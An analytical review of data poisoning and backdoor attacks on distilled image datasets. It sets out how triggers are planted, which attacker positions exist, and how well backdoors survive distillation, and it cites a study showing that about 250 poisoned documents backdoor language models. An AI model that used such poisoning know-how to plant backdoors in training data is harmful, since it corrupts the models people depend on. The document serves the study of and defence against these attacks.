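# Data poisoning and backdoors in distilled datasets compared with ordinary training sets

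## How datasets are distilled, and how backdoors are planted and measured

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains a model almost as well. The small set takes less storage and much less computation to train on, which matters most when someone has to train on the same data many times, for instance to compare hundreds of network designs. Distillation also adds a step, and often a new party, between the people who collect data and the people who train on it. Anyone who can alter the training data can try to make the resulting model err, which is called *data poisoning*. Distillation could remove the poison, but it could also make the problem worse, because the user trains on a handful of strange-looking images whose origin is hard to check.

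### Fifty thousand images into one hundred

The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and ship. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Torralba and colleagues compressed it into 100 synthetic images, ten for each class. A network that reached about 80% accuracy after training on all the photographs reached 54.0% after training on the synthetic images if it started from the same initial weights used in the distillation, and 36.8% if it started from random weights. Training on 100 real photographs picked at random gave only 21.3%, and the untrained network scored 8.8%, no better than guessing.

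Reported accuracies for this example vary. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 64.6%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary training on the whole original dataset. Accuracies can be compared within one paper's set-up, but only loosely between papers.

Researchers measure the size of a distilled set in *images per class*, the number of synthetic examples for each category. The usual settings are 1, 10 and 50, which for CIFAR-10 equal 0.02%, 0.2% and 1% of the original training set.

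Finding the hundred images is an optimisation problem with a second one nested inside it. Write $T$ for the real training set, $S$ for the distilled set and $\theta$ for the weights of a network. $L_T(\theta)$ is the network's average error on the real set and $L_S(\theta)$ its average error on the distilled set. In the notation of Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, the problem is

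$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S}\,L_T(\theta_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_S(\theta).$$

The condition on the right is ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit the distilled set. The expression on the left chooses the distilled set by scoring each candidate on the real data. The algorithm starts from random noise or a few real photographs, trains a network on them briefly, and measures the network's error on a batch of real photographs. It then works backwards through the training steps to find how a small change to each pixel would affect that error, adjusts the pixels to lower it, and repeats the process with a fresh network. At the end, it discards the networks and keeps the pictures as the distilled set.

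Working backwards through many training steps takes a great deal of memory and time, so Wang and colleagues began with a version that takes a single step. They found that, for linear regression, a distilled set that must match full-data training in one step from any starting weights needs at least as many examples as each input has dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. They therefore settled for sets that work across one chosen distribution of starting weights. Images optimised for a single known start look like noise, while those optimised for random starts have recognisable features of their class.

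### What the small set has to match

Most later methods replace the nested problem with one that takes less compute to solve. They differ in which property of the real data the synthetic images must reproduce.

One line of work kept final performance as the goal but made the inner problem easier to solve. In *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020) replaced the network with a kernel method, a kind of regression on similarities between examples. Its best fit has an exact formula, so it needs no training loop. They named the technique kernel inducing points. In *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021) used kernels that imitate infinitely wide convolutional networks and got about 65% on CIFAR-10 from ten images in total. An ordinary network trained on ten such images reached 49.9%. This drop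 matters because the theory of backdoors in distilled sets relies on the kernel version, while most users train ordinary networks.

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen matched gradients instead. A gradient is the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error, and if the distilled set produces the same gradients as the real set throughout training, the two should lead to similar networks:

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t}D\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta L_T(\theta_t)\big)\Big].$$

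Here $D$ measures how much the two gradients differ in direction, layer by layer, and the average is over random starting weights $\theta_0$. The algorithm no longer has to backpropagate through a long chain of training steps.

Matching one step at a time lets small errors pile up over a full training run. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore matched longer stretches. They trained many networks on the real data and saved each one's weights as it went. Next they loaded a saved snapshot $\theta^*_t$ into a new network, trained that network for $N$ steps on the distilled images to reach $\hat\theta_{t+N}$, and compared the result with where the original network had arrived after a much larger number of steps $M$ on real data:

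$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}.$$

The denominator is the distance the original network covered, so late stretches of training, in which weights barely move, still count.

A fourth family drops training from the comparison altogether. Zhao and Bilen (2023), in *Dataset Condensation With Distribution Matching*, passed real and synthetic images through networks with random weights and compared the features that came out. Their method, DM, minimises the gap between the average features of the two sets:

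$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\Big\|\tfrac{1}{|T|}\sum_i\phi_\theta(x_i)-\tfrac{1}{|S|}\sum_j\phi_\theta(s_j)\Big\|^2.$$

Distribution matching (DM) is fast but, in its plain form, rather crude. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* that DM matched the average features, but the features of individual synthetic images scattered and overlapped with those of other classes. Their method, IDM, cuts each synthetic image into parts and enlarges every part to yield more features, adds partly trained networks to the random ones, and penalises synthetic images that a network misclassifies. *DataDAM* (Sajedi, Khaki and colleagues, 2023), also called DAM, keeps the average-feature term and also matches attention maps, which record where in an image each layer of the network responds most strongly.

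The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for small convolutional networks. The standard network in these comparisons reaches 84.8% when trained on the full dataset.

| Training set | 1 image per class | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images picked at random | 14.4 | 26.0 | 43.4 |
| Gradient matching | 28.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| DataDAM | 32.0 | 54.2 | 67.0 |
| Kernel inducing points, moved to an ordinary network | 49.9 | 62.7 | 68.6 |
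| Trajectory matching | 46.3 | 65.3 | 71.6 |

None of these objectives distinguishes planted patterns from natural ones. If a tenth of the aeroplane photographs have a white square in the corner, the square contributes to the gradients, trajectories and average features just as wings and sky do. All of these patterns must then share the limited space in one, ten or fifty synthetic images.

### Larger datasets, and the state of the field

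The matching methods struggled with anything larger than small images. *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel* (Yin, Xing and Shen, 2023) made distillation manageable for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of full-size photographs, by splitting the work into stages. Its method, SRe2L, first trains an ordinary model on the real data or uses a pretrained one. Then, without the real data, it optimises synthetic images until the frozen model classifies them correctly and its internal activations have the same means and variances as those recorded on the real dataset. Finally, the same model gives the images *soft labels*, which spread probability over the classes (mostly "tabby cat", a little "tiger cat"), whereas a hard label names just one. At 50 images per class, the method reached 60.8% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, 32.9 percentage points above the best earlier result.

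Everything in such a set has passed through one trained model, so a planted pattern reaches the synthetic images only through what the model learned from it. The pattern can also re-enter through the labels. Yin and colleagues used off-the-shelf networks for ImageNet-1K, which means that whoever supplies the network also influences the distilled set.

Other large-scale methods use image generators. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025), a survey of work from 2023 to 2025, lists several built on diffusion models, the technology behind most picture-generating software. One of these, D4M, reaches 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with 100 images per class and 68.1% with 200. On CIFAR-10, which has small images, the best result listed for one image per class is 58.6%, roughly double that of gradient matching. ImageNet-21K, with some 21,000 classes, is much harder, and 34.9% with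 20 images per class is considered a good score. Liu and Du judge 10 to 50 images per class the most practical range, since accuracy gains shrink above it.

A distilled dataset can still be large. Fifty images for each of a thousand classes make 50,000 images, as many as the CIFAR-10 training set, and nobody will look through them one by one. The soft labels can take up more than thirty times as much storage as the images, according to work that Liu and Du describe.

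Their survey covers studies in continual learning (training on new tasks without losing old ones), federated learning (training across many devices without pooling their data), medical imaging and video. Among more recent papers, *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) proposes distillation for spotting financial fraud, *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) deals with text, and *Room for Supervision* (2026) deals with object detection. Work on generators also continues, as in *Disentangled Embedding Optimization for Diffusion-Based Dataset Distillation* (2026). These research proposals don't establish that distilled sets have become a normal commercial product. Liu, Li and colleagues expected in 2023 that companies would sell distillation as a service, and much of the worry about dishonest distillers rests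 on that expectation.

Early security work studied older distillation methods. Liu, Li and colleagues attacked the original method and gradient matching, while Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023) analysed kernel inducing points in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*. Their findings may not apply to datasets generated by diffusion models.

### Two things that are easily confused with it

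Knowledge distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, while dataset distillation produces a dataset that users can train a model of their choice on. The two overlap somewhat, since dataset distillation methods such as SRe2L borrow from knowledge distillation by using a trained model's outputs as labels.

Coreset selection also yields a small training set, by choosing a subset of real examples. At ten images per class on CIFAR-10, choosing the photographs closest to each class's centre gives 31.6% accuracy, less than half of what trajectory matching gets from the same number of synthetic images. The difference also matters for security. A selected subset either contains a poisoned photograph or leaves it out, and an inspector can trace every picture to its source, whereas a synthetic image has no single source because it blends influences from thousands of originals.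 Some recent methods combine elements of both approaches. FocusDD, which is included in Liu and Du's survey, assembles its images from important crops of real photographs and shrunken backgrounds.

### Poison with and without a trigger

Poisoning without a trigger changes how a model treats ordinary inputs. An attacker might mislabel examples at random to lower accuracy overall, or try to cause one specific error, such as classifying cats as dogs. Wang and colleagues used distillation to create poison of the second kind in the paper that introduced dataset distillation. They optimised synthetic images so that a single training step on them would make a well-trained classifier mistake one chosen category for another while still classifying the others correctly. Most later research has instead studied what happens when poison gets into data that someone distils.

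A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a *trigger*, a pattern such as a small white square in one corner. Without the square, the model behaves normally, so the owner's routine tests turn up nothing. With it, the model assigns the image to the *target class*, the category the attacker has chosen. Chung and colleagues write the making of a triggered example as

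$$x_b=(1-m)\odot x_a+m\odot \tau,\qquad y_b=y_\tau,$$

where $x_a$ is a clean image, $\tau$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask that marks where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, and $y_\tau$ is the target class. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the standard attack a small number of these examples go into a large clean set, and a model trained on the mixture learns both the real task and the shortcut from square to target.

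The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. One per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, enough to repeat the association many times but few enough to be hard to spot among the rest. In a distilled set of a hundred images, one per cent is a single image. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the raw data or the distilled set.

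How the attacker chooses the trigger also matters. A *fixed trigger*, usually the white square, is chosen without regard to how the data will be distilled. A *tuned trigger* is optimised to survive distillation.

### Two scores, and what counts as chance

Researchers measure a backdoor with two numbers. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

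Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 for each of ten classes, and the attacker's target is "aeroplane". The model labels 620 images correctly, so clean accuracy is 62%. The experimenter then adds the white square to all 1,000 images and runs the model on them again. If it labels 870 of them as aeroplanes, the attack success rate is 87%.

A model with no backdoor will still score above zero on that test. For example, a model with 62% accuracy that ignores the square and spreads its mistakes evenly across ten classes of 100 images will recognise 62 of the 100 real aeroplanes. It will also misclassify 38% of the other 900 images, which is 342, and label a ninth of those, 38, as "aeroplane". That makes 100 "aeroplane" labels out of 1,000 images, or 10%. The total is the same at any level of accuracy, so the chance level is about 10% with ten balanced classes and 1% with a hundred.

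Published attack success rates are hard to compare for two reasons. First, some experimenters leave the target class out of the triggered test, because labelling an aeroplane "aeroplane" is not evidence of a backdoor. In the example above, the clean model would then score 38 out of 900, about 4%, and a perfect one would score zero. Liu, Li and colleagues add the trigger to the whole test set, so 10% is the right floor for their CIFAR-10 results. Second, weak models often favour certain classes. A network trained on ten synthetic images might classify a fifth of all images as aeroplanes, and a 20% attack success rate would then be no evidence of a backdoor. The safest baseline is the score of a model trained on an unpoisoned distilled set and tested on the same triggered images.

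Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. If the attacker's target class is "aeroplane", a broken model that gives that answer to every input has a perfect attack success rate. But on a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy is only 10%, so its owner would quickly discard it. Distillation lowers clean accuracy even without an attack, so measuring how much the attack lowers it requires comparing a poisoned distilled set with an unpoisoned distilled set of the same size. If the attack success rate falls after distillation, the compression may have filtered out the trigger in particular, or the model may have learned less about everything.

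### Three places for an attacker to stand

A *contributor* can alter only raw data, for example by uploading doctored pictures to a site from which others collect training images. Contributors don't run the distillation and may not know that it will happen. Someone with the same access also threatens training on the full dataset.

A *distiller* runs the distillation. Liu, Li and colleagues describe two ways a customer can end up with a dishonest one. The customer may send a dataset to a service for compression, or buy a ready-made distilled set because it is cheaper than the original. In their account, the distiller controls the whole process and can adjust a trigger while the synthetic images are being made. It doesn't need control over where the raw data comes from, and it can't influence how the customer trains the *downstream model*, the model that a user trains on the distilled set.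 The closest equivalent in full-data training is a dishonest dataset supplier, who can also alter anything before delivery but has to hide the changes among real photographs that a customer can check against their sources.

An *interceptor* alters the finished distilled set, for example on a download server, and has neither the original data nor control of the distillation. Attackers can also tamper with an ordinary dataset after its release, but a distilled set has far fewer images, and each has far more influence on training. The interceptor can also alter the soft labels that some methods include, and the recommended learning rate (the size of step to take in training) that both the original method and trajectory matching produce.

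| Attacker | Can alter | Cannot alter | Counterpart in full-data training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Some raw examples, perhaps with their labels | The distillation, the finished set, the user's training | The same attacker |
| Distiller | The data it receives, the distillation and the finished set | The user's training | A dishonest dataset supplier, roughly |
| Interceptor | The finished set, including any soft labels | The raw data, the distillation, the user's training | Someone who tampers with a released dataset |

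An attack can require different access from what its inventors assumed. The simplest attack that Liu, Li and colleagues tested adds a white square to raw images and then runs an unmodified distillation. They present the attacker as the distiller, who can poison any share of the data, but a contributor with enough uploads could do the same. Evidence from that attack is therefore relevant to both kinds of attacker, as long as a contributor could plausibly reach the poisoning rate used.

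Only the contributor's attack allows a clean comparison with full-data training. An experimenter can poison a raw dataset, train one model on it directly and another on its distilled version, and compare their scores, with everything except the compression held equal. For a distiller or an interceptor, the comparison depends on which full-data attacker the experimenter chooses as the counterpart, and reasonable experimenters could choose differently.

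## Tests with ordinary triggers placed in the raw data

Separate papers on distilled and ordinary training sets suggest that distillation usually stops a small fixed trigger that a contributor plants in the raw data, but there are some large exceptions. The main studies of backdoors in distilled sets did not directly compare the two kinds of set for a small patch at a known poisoning rate.

### What a small patch does to full-data training

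In ordinary training, a small patch works at low poisoning rates. In BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that runs many backdoor attacks under the same conditions, a white patch on 1% of CIFAR-10 gives an attack success rate of roughly 75%, with clean accuracy still above 90%. Poisoning 10% raises the success rate to about 95%. These scores come from a residual network, which is larger and more accurate than the small networks common in distillation research, so they allow only a rough comparison with distilled results, and a difference of a few points would not be meaningful.

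The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the dataset. In the 2025 paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor was modest, since the trigger phrase only made the model produce gibberish. Image classifiers may not follow the same rule. If they do, an attacker would need about the same number of poisoned images for a large dataset as for a small one, as long as someone trains on all of it.

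### NaiveAttack in 2023

Liu and colleagues ran the earliest tests of a fixed trigger added to data before distillation. Their NaiveAttack puts a white 2×2-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 1% of the raw images and relabels them as the target class. In CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, which a contributor could plausibly upload.

They distilled the poisoned data to ten images per class, using either the original distillation method or gradient matching, and then trained new networks on the results: AlexNet, an early image classifier, and a small convolutional network. Besides CIFAR-10, they used three other ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), STL-10 (photographs much like CIFAR-10's) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over ten runs. For networks trained on unpoisoned distilled sets, the rate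 was between 4% and 12%.

| Distillation method and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, AlexNet | 10.3 | 69.2 | 12.3 | 79.7 |
| Original method, small convolutional network | 12.6 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 71.2 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 11.8 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 33.3 |
| Gradient matching, small convolutional network | 10.2 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 43.0 |

The backdoor almost disappeared in eleven of the sixteen settings. The other five scores range from 33% to 80%, and four of them are on SVHN. Liu and colleagues write both that the attack "generally performs well" and that it doesn't give an effective backdoor. Their results outside SVHN fit the second description better.

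The exceptions still rule out any general claim that distillation removes triggers. On CIFAR-10 with the original method, the same poison succeeded 69% of the time with AlexNet and 10.5% of the time with the small convolutional network. AlexNet also had higher clean accuracy, at 64.6% against 47.8%. A contributor's success can therefore depend on a network that someone else chooses and that the contributor may never learn about. The AlexNet result should be repeated, though, because its published averages for attack success and clean accuracy are each the same to three decimal places at one image per class as at ten, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

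The SVHN results under gradient matching varied widely, with standard deviations of 27 and 19 percentage points, so the backdoor probably took hold in some runs and not in others. The networks were also inaccurate. The small convolutional one classified only 21.5% of clean digits correctly, so its owner would have been unlikely to use it. With larger distilled sets, however, the attack also worked on a more accurate network. At 50 images per class, AlexNet with gradient matching had a 76% attack success rate and 74% clean accuracy.

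On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a chance level of 1%, the attack failed in three of four settings. In the fourth, AlexNet with the original method, it succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 1.4% for an unpoisoned distilled set, so the trigger had a weak but clear effect.

The attacks failed even when the networks learned to classify clean images, so poor learning overall doesn't explain the failures. On Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet had 86.7% clean accuracy and still ignored the trigger. Liu and colleagues also tracked both scores during gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with the small convolutional network. Clean accuracy rose from 25.4% to 32.0% as the synthetic images improved, but attack success stayed around 10% throughout. They suspected that the compression was responsible and that the optimisation treats some of the backdoor information as noise, but they didn't isolate the cause.

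Making the four-pixel trigger slightly larger changed some of the results. With AlexNet and the original method on Fashion-MNIST, still at a 1% poisoning rate, success rose from 10% for a 2×2 square to 73% for 3×3 and 93% for 4×4, while clean accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. But success with the 4×4 square never exceeded 15% on STL-10, or 16% with gradient matching on CIFAR-10. Kernel methods are also sensitive to trigger size. Success also rose at much higher poisoning rates, but few contributors control a tenth of a dataset, let alone half.

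In most of these tests, the poison did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy. AlexNet scored 64.6% on CIFAR-10 after the attack and 64.9% without it.

### Retests with distribution matching

Three years later, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reran NaiveAttack in *InkDrop* as a baseline for their own stealthier attack. They distilled the same four ten-class datasets and Tiny-ImageNet to 50 images per class, using three distribution-matching methods (DM, IDM and DataDAM) and two networks. On the ten-class datasets, NaiveAttack's average success rate was between 8.6% and 12.4% in all 24 settings, about the 10% expected by chance.

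The results differ most on SVHN. At 50 images per class, Liu and colleagues had measured attack success rates of 76% to 91%, while Yang and colleagues measured 11% to 12%. Yang and colleagues' networks classified house numbers with 70% to 89% clean accuracy, so weak learning can't explain the low success rates.

One explanation for the scores, which may well be right, is that distribution matching loses the trigger where the older methods sometimes kept it. The attack itself may also have changed. Yang and colleagues don't give a poisoning rate for NaiveAttack, and they describe it as adding the trigger to images of the target class, whereas Liu and colleagues had put it on images of any class and relabelled them. This could matter a great deal, because the square is the only useful clue when a patched frog is labelled "aeroplane", but a network has little need to learn the square if every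 patched picture already shows an aeroplane and it can get the label right from the wings. Yang and colleagues' description may just be loosely worded, but if it is accurate, the scores reflect a weaker attack as well as a different kind of distillation.

Tiny-ImageNet needs separate treatment because its chance level is unclear. The full dataset has 200 classes, which would put chance at 0.5%. NaiveAttack scored between 4.2% and 7.0% with the small convolutional network, and between 0% and 1.0% with a version of AlexNet. If chance is 0.5%, a score of 7% would indicate a weak but real backdoor.

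However, Yang and colleagues almost certainly used a subset of Tiny-ImageNet, though they don't say so. Their convolutional networks classified about half of the clean test images correctly, which is more than such small networks usually achieve on all 200 classes, even with the full training data. The clean accuracies in their defence tests are also all exact tenths of a per cent, as they would be with 1,000 test images. Tiny-ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 1,000 images would mean 20 classes and a chance level of 5%. If they did use 20 classes, the trigger failed here as well.

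### How an average dilutes a trigger

Distribution matching might lose a trigger that full-data training learns. Suppose, for example, that a contributor adds a trigger patch to 500 random images from CIFAR-10's 50,000 and labels them all "aeroplane". About 50 of them were already aeroplanes, so the class grows from 5,000 images to about 5,450, of which about 9.2% have the trigger.

Training on the full dataset uses each of those 500 images individually in every pass through the data. About 450 of them show frogs, ships and other things that aren't aeroplanes. Each one the network gets wrong increases its training loss, and learning the white square is an easy way to get nearly all of them right.

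Plain distribution matching sees only the average features of the class. Write $\mu_c$ for the average features of the 4,950 unpatched aeroplanes and $\mu_p$ for those of the 500 patched images. The average that the synthetic aeroplanes must match is

$$\mu=\frac{4950\,\mu_c+500\,\mu_p}{5450}\approx\mu_c+0.092\,(\mu_p-\mu_c).$$

The poison has moved the target by 9.2% of the distance between the two averages. What does it cost the optimiser to ignore this shift and reproduce only the clean aeroplanes? The method minimises the squared gap, so the cost is

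$$0.092^2\,\|\mu_p-\mu_c\|^2\approx0.0084\,\|\mu_p-\mu_c\|^2.$$

That is less than 1% of what the penalty for leaving out the poison would be if every image in the class were patched. Because of the squaring, halving the poison's share of the class cuts the penalty to a quarter.

Most of the shift probably comes from the objects in the patched images rather than from the square. The 2×2 square covers 4 of an image's 1,024 pixels, while nine tenths of the patched images show something other than an aeroplane. The difference between $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ is therefore largely the difference between a mixture of all ten classes and a collection of aeroplanes. An optimiser that follows the shift could make its aeroplanes slightly more like frogs and ships without reproducing the square in the corner.

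Even a perfect match can leave the trigger in a form that doesn't work. For example, a feature might measure the brightness of the square, with a value of 1 when the square is fully there and 0 when it is absent. The poisoned class then has an average of 0.092. Ten synthetic images can reach this average if one has an almost complete square and nine have none, or if all ten have a square at about 9% strength. Average-feature matching scores the two solutions equally on this feature, but a downstream model trained on ten faint squares may not react to a bright white one.

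The older methods keep more information about individual images. In the original method, every patched frog that the network classifies as a frog adds to the error that the distilled set must reduce. Gradient matching averages over images, but images that a network gets badly wrong tend to produce large gradients, which give them disproportionate influence. This fits the results, in which the trigger sometimes survived the older methods and never survived distribution matching. The explanation is only a sketch, because practical versions of distribution matching use many networks and extra terms, and the two sets of experiments differ in other ways.

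The example also suggests that distillation could help more as the raw dataset grows. If the clean dataset were ten times larger and the contributor still patched 500 images, full-data training would still include all 500. That could be enough to implant the backdoor if image classifiers behaved like the language models in the 2025 experiments. In the average, however, the triggered images would be only 1% of the target class, and the penalty for ignoring them would fall by a factor of more than 80. This remains a prediction, because none of the experiments described here varied the size of the clean dataset while holding the number of poisoned images fixed.

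### One patched image out of a hundred

Liu and colleagues also tried poisoning a finished distilled set directly, as a distiller or an interceptor could. They took 100 synthetic CIFAR-10 images made with the original method and patched one of them, matching the usual poisoning rate of 1%. The small convolutional network trained on this set had an attack success rate of 15.2% and a clean accuracy of 40.5%.

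Their unpoisoned distilled sets had scored at most 12%, so one patched image had almost no effect. It may also have lowered clean accuracy, since the same network reached about 48% in the NaiveAttack tests, although the two results come from separate experiments. Liu and colleagues added that a person can easily look through 100 images and spot the odd one. They concluded that the classical attack doesn't work on distilled sets and then developed a tuned trigger. But their test covers one method, one network and one patched image, so it can't show that tampering with a finished set fails in general.

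The result may also apply to small sets of real images. Suppose someone skipped distillation and kept ten images per class, drawn at random from the poisoned CIFAR-10 in the worked example. The aeroplane class would contain 0.92 triggered images on average, and none in 38% of draws. That is about as much poison as in the set with a single patched image, so this set might be just as harmless. At 50 images per class, the average would be 4.6 triggered images, and fewer than 1% of draws would contain none.

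Any drastic reduction in data may therefore give the same protection as distillation. None of these studies tested this by training on a random real subset of the same size as the distilled set. If the random subset also lost the backdoor, the protection would come from the small number of images, but if only the distilled set lost it, distillation itself would be removing the trigger.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

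The other missing control is training on the full dataset with the same poison. Liu and colleagues didn't include it for NaiveAttack, and neither did Yang and colleagues. Chung and colleagues report a test without distillation in an appendix, but only for triggers that cover the whole image.

One of these triggers overlays the entire image with white at 30% strength. An ordinary convolutional network trained on the full poisoned CIFAR-10 assigned 95.5% of test images with the trigger to the target class. After distillation to 100 images with kernel inducing points, the figure was 75.9%. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the success rate was 99.4% with full-data training and 62.7% with a distilled set of 430 images. Distillation lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 37 on GTSRB, but the backdoor still worked on most test images with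 the trigger.

The full-data scores come from a convolutional network and the distilled scores from a kernel model, so some of the drop could be due to the change of model. Chung and colleagues also don't give a poisoning rate for either test. They report a 100% success rate for a fully opaque white overlay both with and without distillation, but this result is not very informative, because the overlay turns every test picture into the same white square and leaves the model only one input to memorise.

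The table shows which comparisons the studies made. Percentages are attack success rates.

| Test | Poisoning rate | Full data | Distilled set | Unpoisoned distilled set | Random real subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveAttack in 2023, 10 images per class, ten-class datasets | 1% | Not tested | 9–80% | 4–12% | Not tested |
| NaiveAttack in 2026, 50 images per class, ten-class datasets | Not stated | Not tested | 9–12% | Not reported | Not tested |
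| White fog on CIFAR-10, 100 distilled images | Not stated | 95.5% | 75.9% | Not reported | Not tested |
| White fog on GTSRB, 430 distilled images | Not stated | 99.4% | 62.7% | Not reported | Not tested |

For a small patch, the best available comparison is between an attack success rate of roughly 75% in BackdoorBench and about 10% in most distilled sets. The networks, patches and training procedures also differ, but those differences would have to account for some 65 percentage points to cancel the advantage of distillation, which seems unlikely in the settings where NaiveAttack failed. It is much less clear how much of the gap is due to distillation, and for larger triggers the advantage is smaller or absent.

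### Where the claim of resistance comes from

Some researchers treat it as established that distillation protects against backdoors. Chung and colleagues write in their abstract that recent studies have shown its ability to "counteract backdoor risks" in the original training data. They name no such study there or in their introduction, where they warn that badly designed triggers can be diluted and then cite Liu and colleagues for showing that a backdoor can survive distillation.

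Their own results don't support a general claim either. A 2×2 white square trigger still had a 66% success rate after kernel distillation at ten images per class, but the rate fell to 14% when they trained an ordinary residual network on the distilled images.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Distillation*, similarly describe a common belief that distilled datasets are "inherently resistant" to backdoor attacks. Their only source for this is the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, whose main finding is close to the opposite. A distiller who tunes the trigger during distillation can reach success rates near 100% in most settings.

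The paper's NaiveAttack failures and its test with one patched image support a narrower claim, that a small fixed trigger in 1% of the raw data often fails to survive distillation. Yang, Yan and colleagues didn't test that case, because their attacker is an interceptor. The evidence for resistance covers only attacks by contributors to the raw data, so a customer can't rely on it when the distiller is dishonest or someone has tampered with the download.

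## Tests with poison that uses no trigger

A contributor can poison data without a backdoor by attaching wrong labels, altering images to lower the model's overall accuracy, or altering them to make the model misclassify one chosen input. Distillation works well despite random wrong labels but less well with consistent ones, and targeted poison can survive it. Nobody appears to have published a test of what distillation does to "unlearnable" data, the best-known recent form of accuracy-lowering poison.

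### Why random label errors cancel

If 40% of the labels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of horses are wrong, 600 photographs are still labeled "horse". Random errors spread the other 400 over nine classes, about 44 in each, while consistent errors might label all 400 "ship". In both cases "horse" is still the most common label. At an error rate of 60%, only 400 photographs are labeled "horse". That is still the most common label if the errors are random, because each wrong class gets about 67 photographs, but not if all 600 errors are "ship". With ten classes and random errors, the correct label stops being the most common only when more than 90% of the labels are wrong.

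The same thing happens to the average features that distribution matching copies. Write $\mu_{\text{ship}}$ and $\mu_{\text{horse}}$ for the true averages of two classes and $\bar\mu$ for the average of all ten. At an error rate of 40%, the images labelled "ship" have the average

$$0.556\,\mu_{\text{ship}}+0.444\,\bar\mu\ \text{ (random errors)},\qquad 0.6\,\mu_{\text{ship}}+0.4\,\mu_{\text{horse}}\ \text{ (horses labelled as ships)}.$$

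Random errors pull every class towards the same centre, so the classes end up closer together, but the differences between them still point the same way. Consistent errors pull ships towards horses in particular, and adding more examples with the same errors doesn't help.

Memorisation is a likely reason why distillation does better than full-data training, even though both have the same correctly labelled majority to learn from. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust-Aware Diversion for Data-Effective Distillation* that networks fit correctly labelled examples first and wrongly labelled ones later. A network trained for long enough on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong can memorise many of the 20,000 errors. A distilled set of ten or fifty synthetic images per class is too small to hold them.

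### Distilled sets compared with full noisy data

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild*, proposed using distillation to clean up bad labels. They tested DATM, a form of trajectory matching; DANCE, a form of distribution matching; and RCIG, a descendant of the original nested approach. With random errors in 60% or 80% of CIFAR-10's labels, training on one distilled image per class gave better accuracy than training on the full noisy dataset. When the errors consistently mislabeled one class as a similar one, most methods did worse than training on the full dataset.

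Two years later, some of the same researchers published detailed figures in *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested three kinds of label errors on CIFAR-10. Random errors could change a label to any other class. Class-to-class errors followed fixed rules, such as labelling trucks as cars and cats as dogs. Human errors came from CIFAR-10N, a version of the dataset with labels from paid annotators. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a small convolutional network, which reaches about 85% when trained on the full dataset with correct labels.

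| Label errors | Full noisy data | Random real images, 50 per class | DANCE, 50 | DATM, 50 | DATM, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 76.1 | 38.8 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 81.9 |
| Random, 40% | 66.2 | 27.6 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| Class-to-class, 20% | 80.2 | 44.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| Class-to-class, 40% | 71.1 | 40.0 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 |
| Human, 9% | 82.5 | 43.4 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 83.0 |
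| Human, 40% | 67.1 | 35.8 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 75.3 |

With 40% random label errors, training on 500 synthetic images in total gave slightly better results than training on 50,000 real images with noisy labels. DATM's lead grew to about ten percentage points at 1,000 images per class, although a set that size is a fifth as large as the original. With 20% random label errors, no existing method beat the full data at 50 images per class, which contradicts the 2024 paper's report that fewer than 50 were enough.

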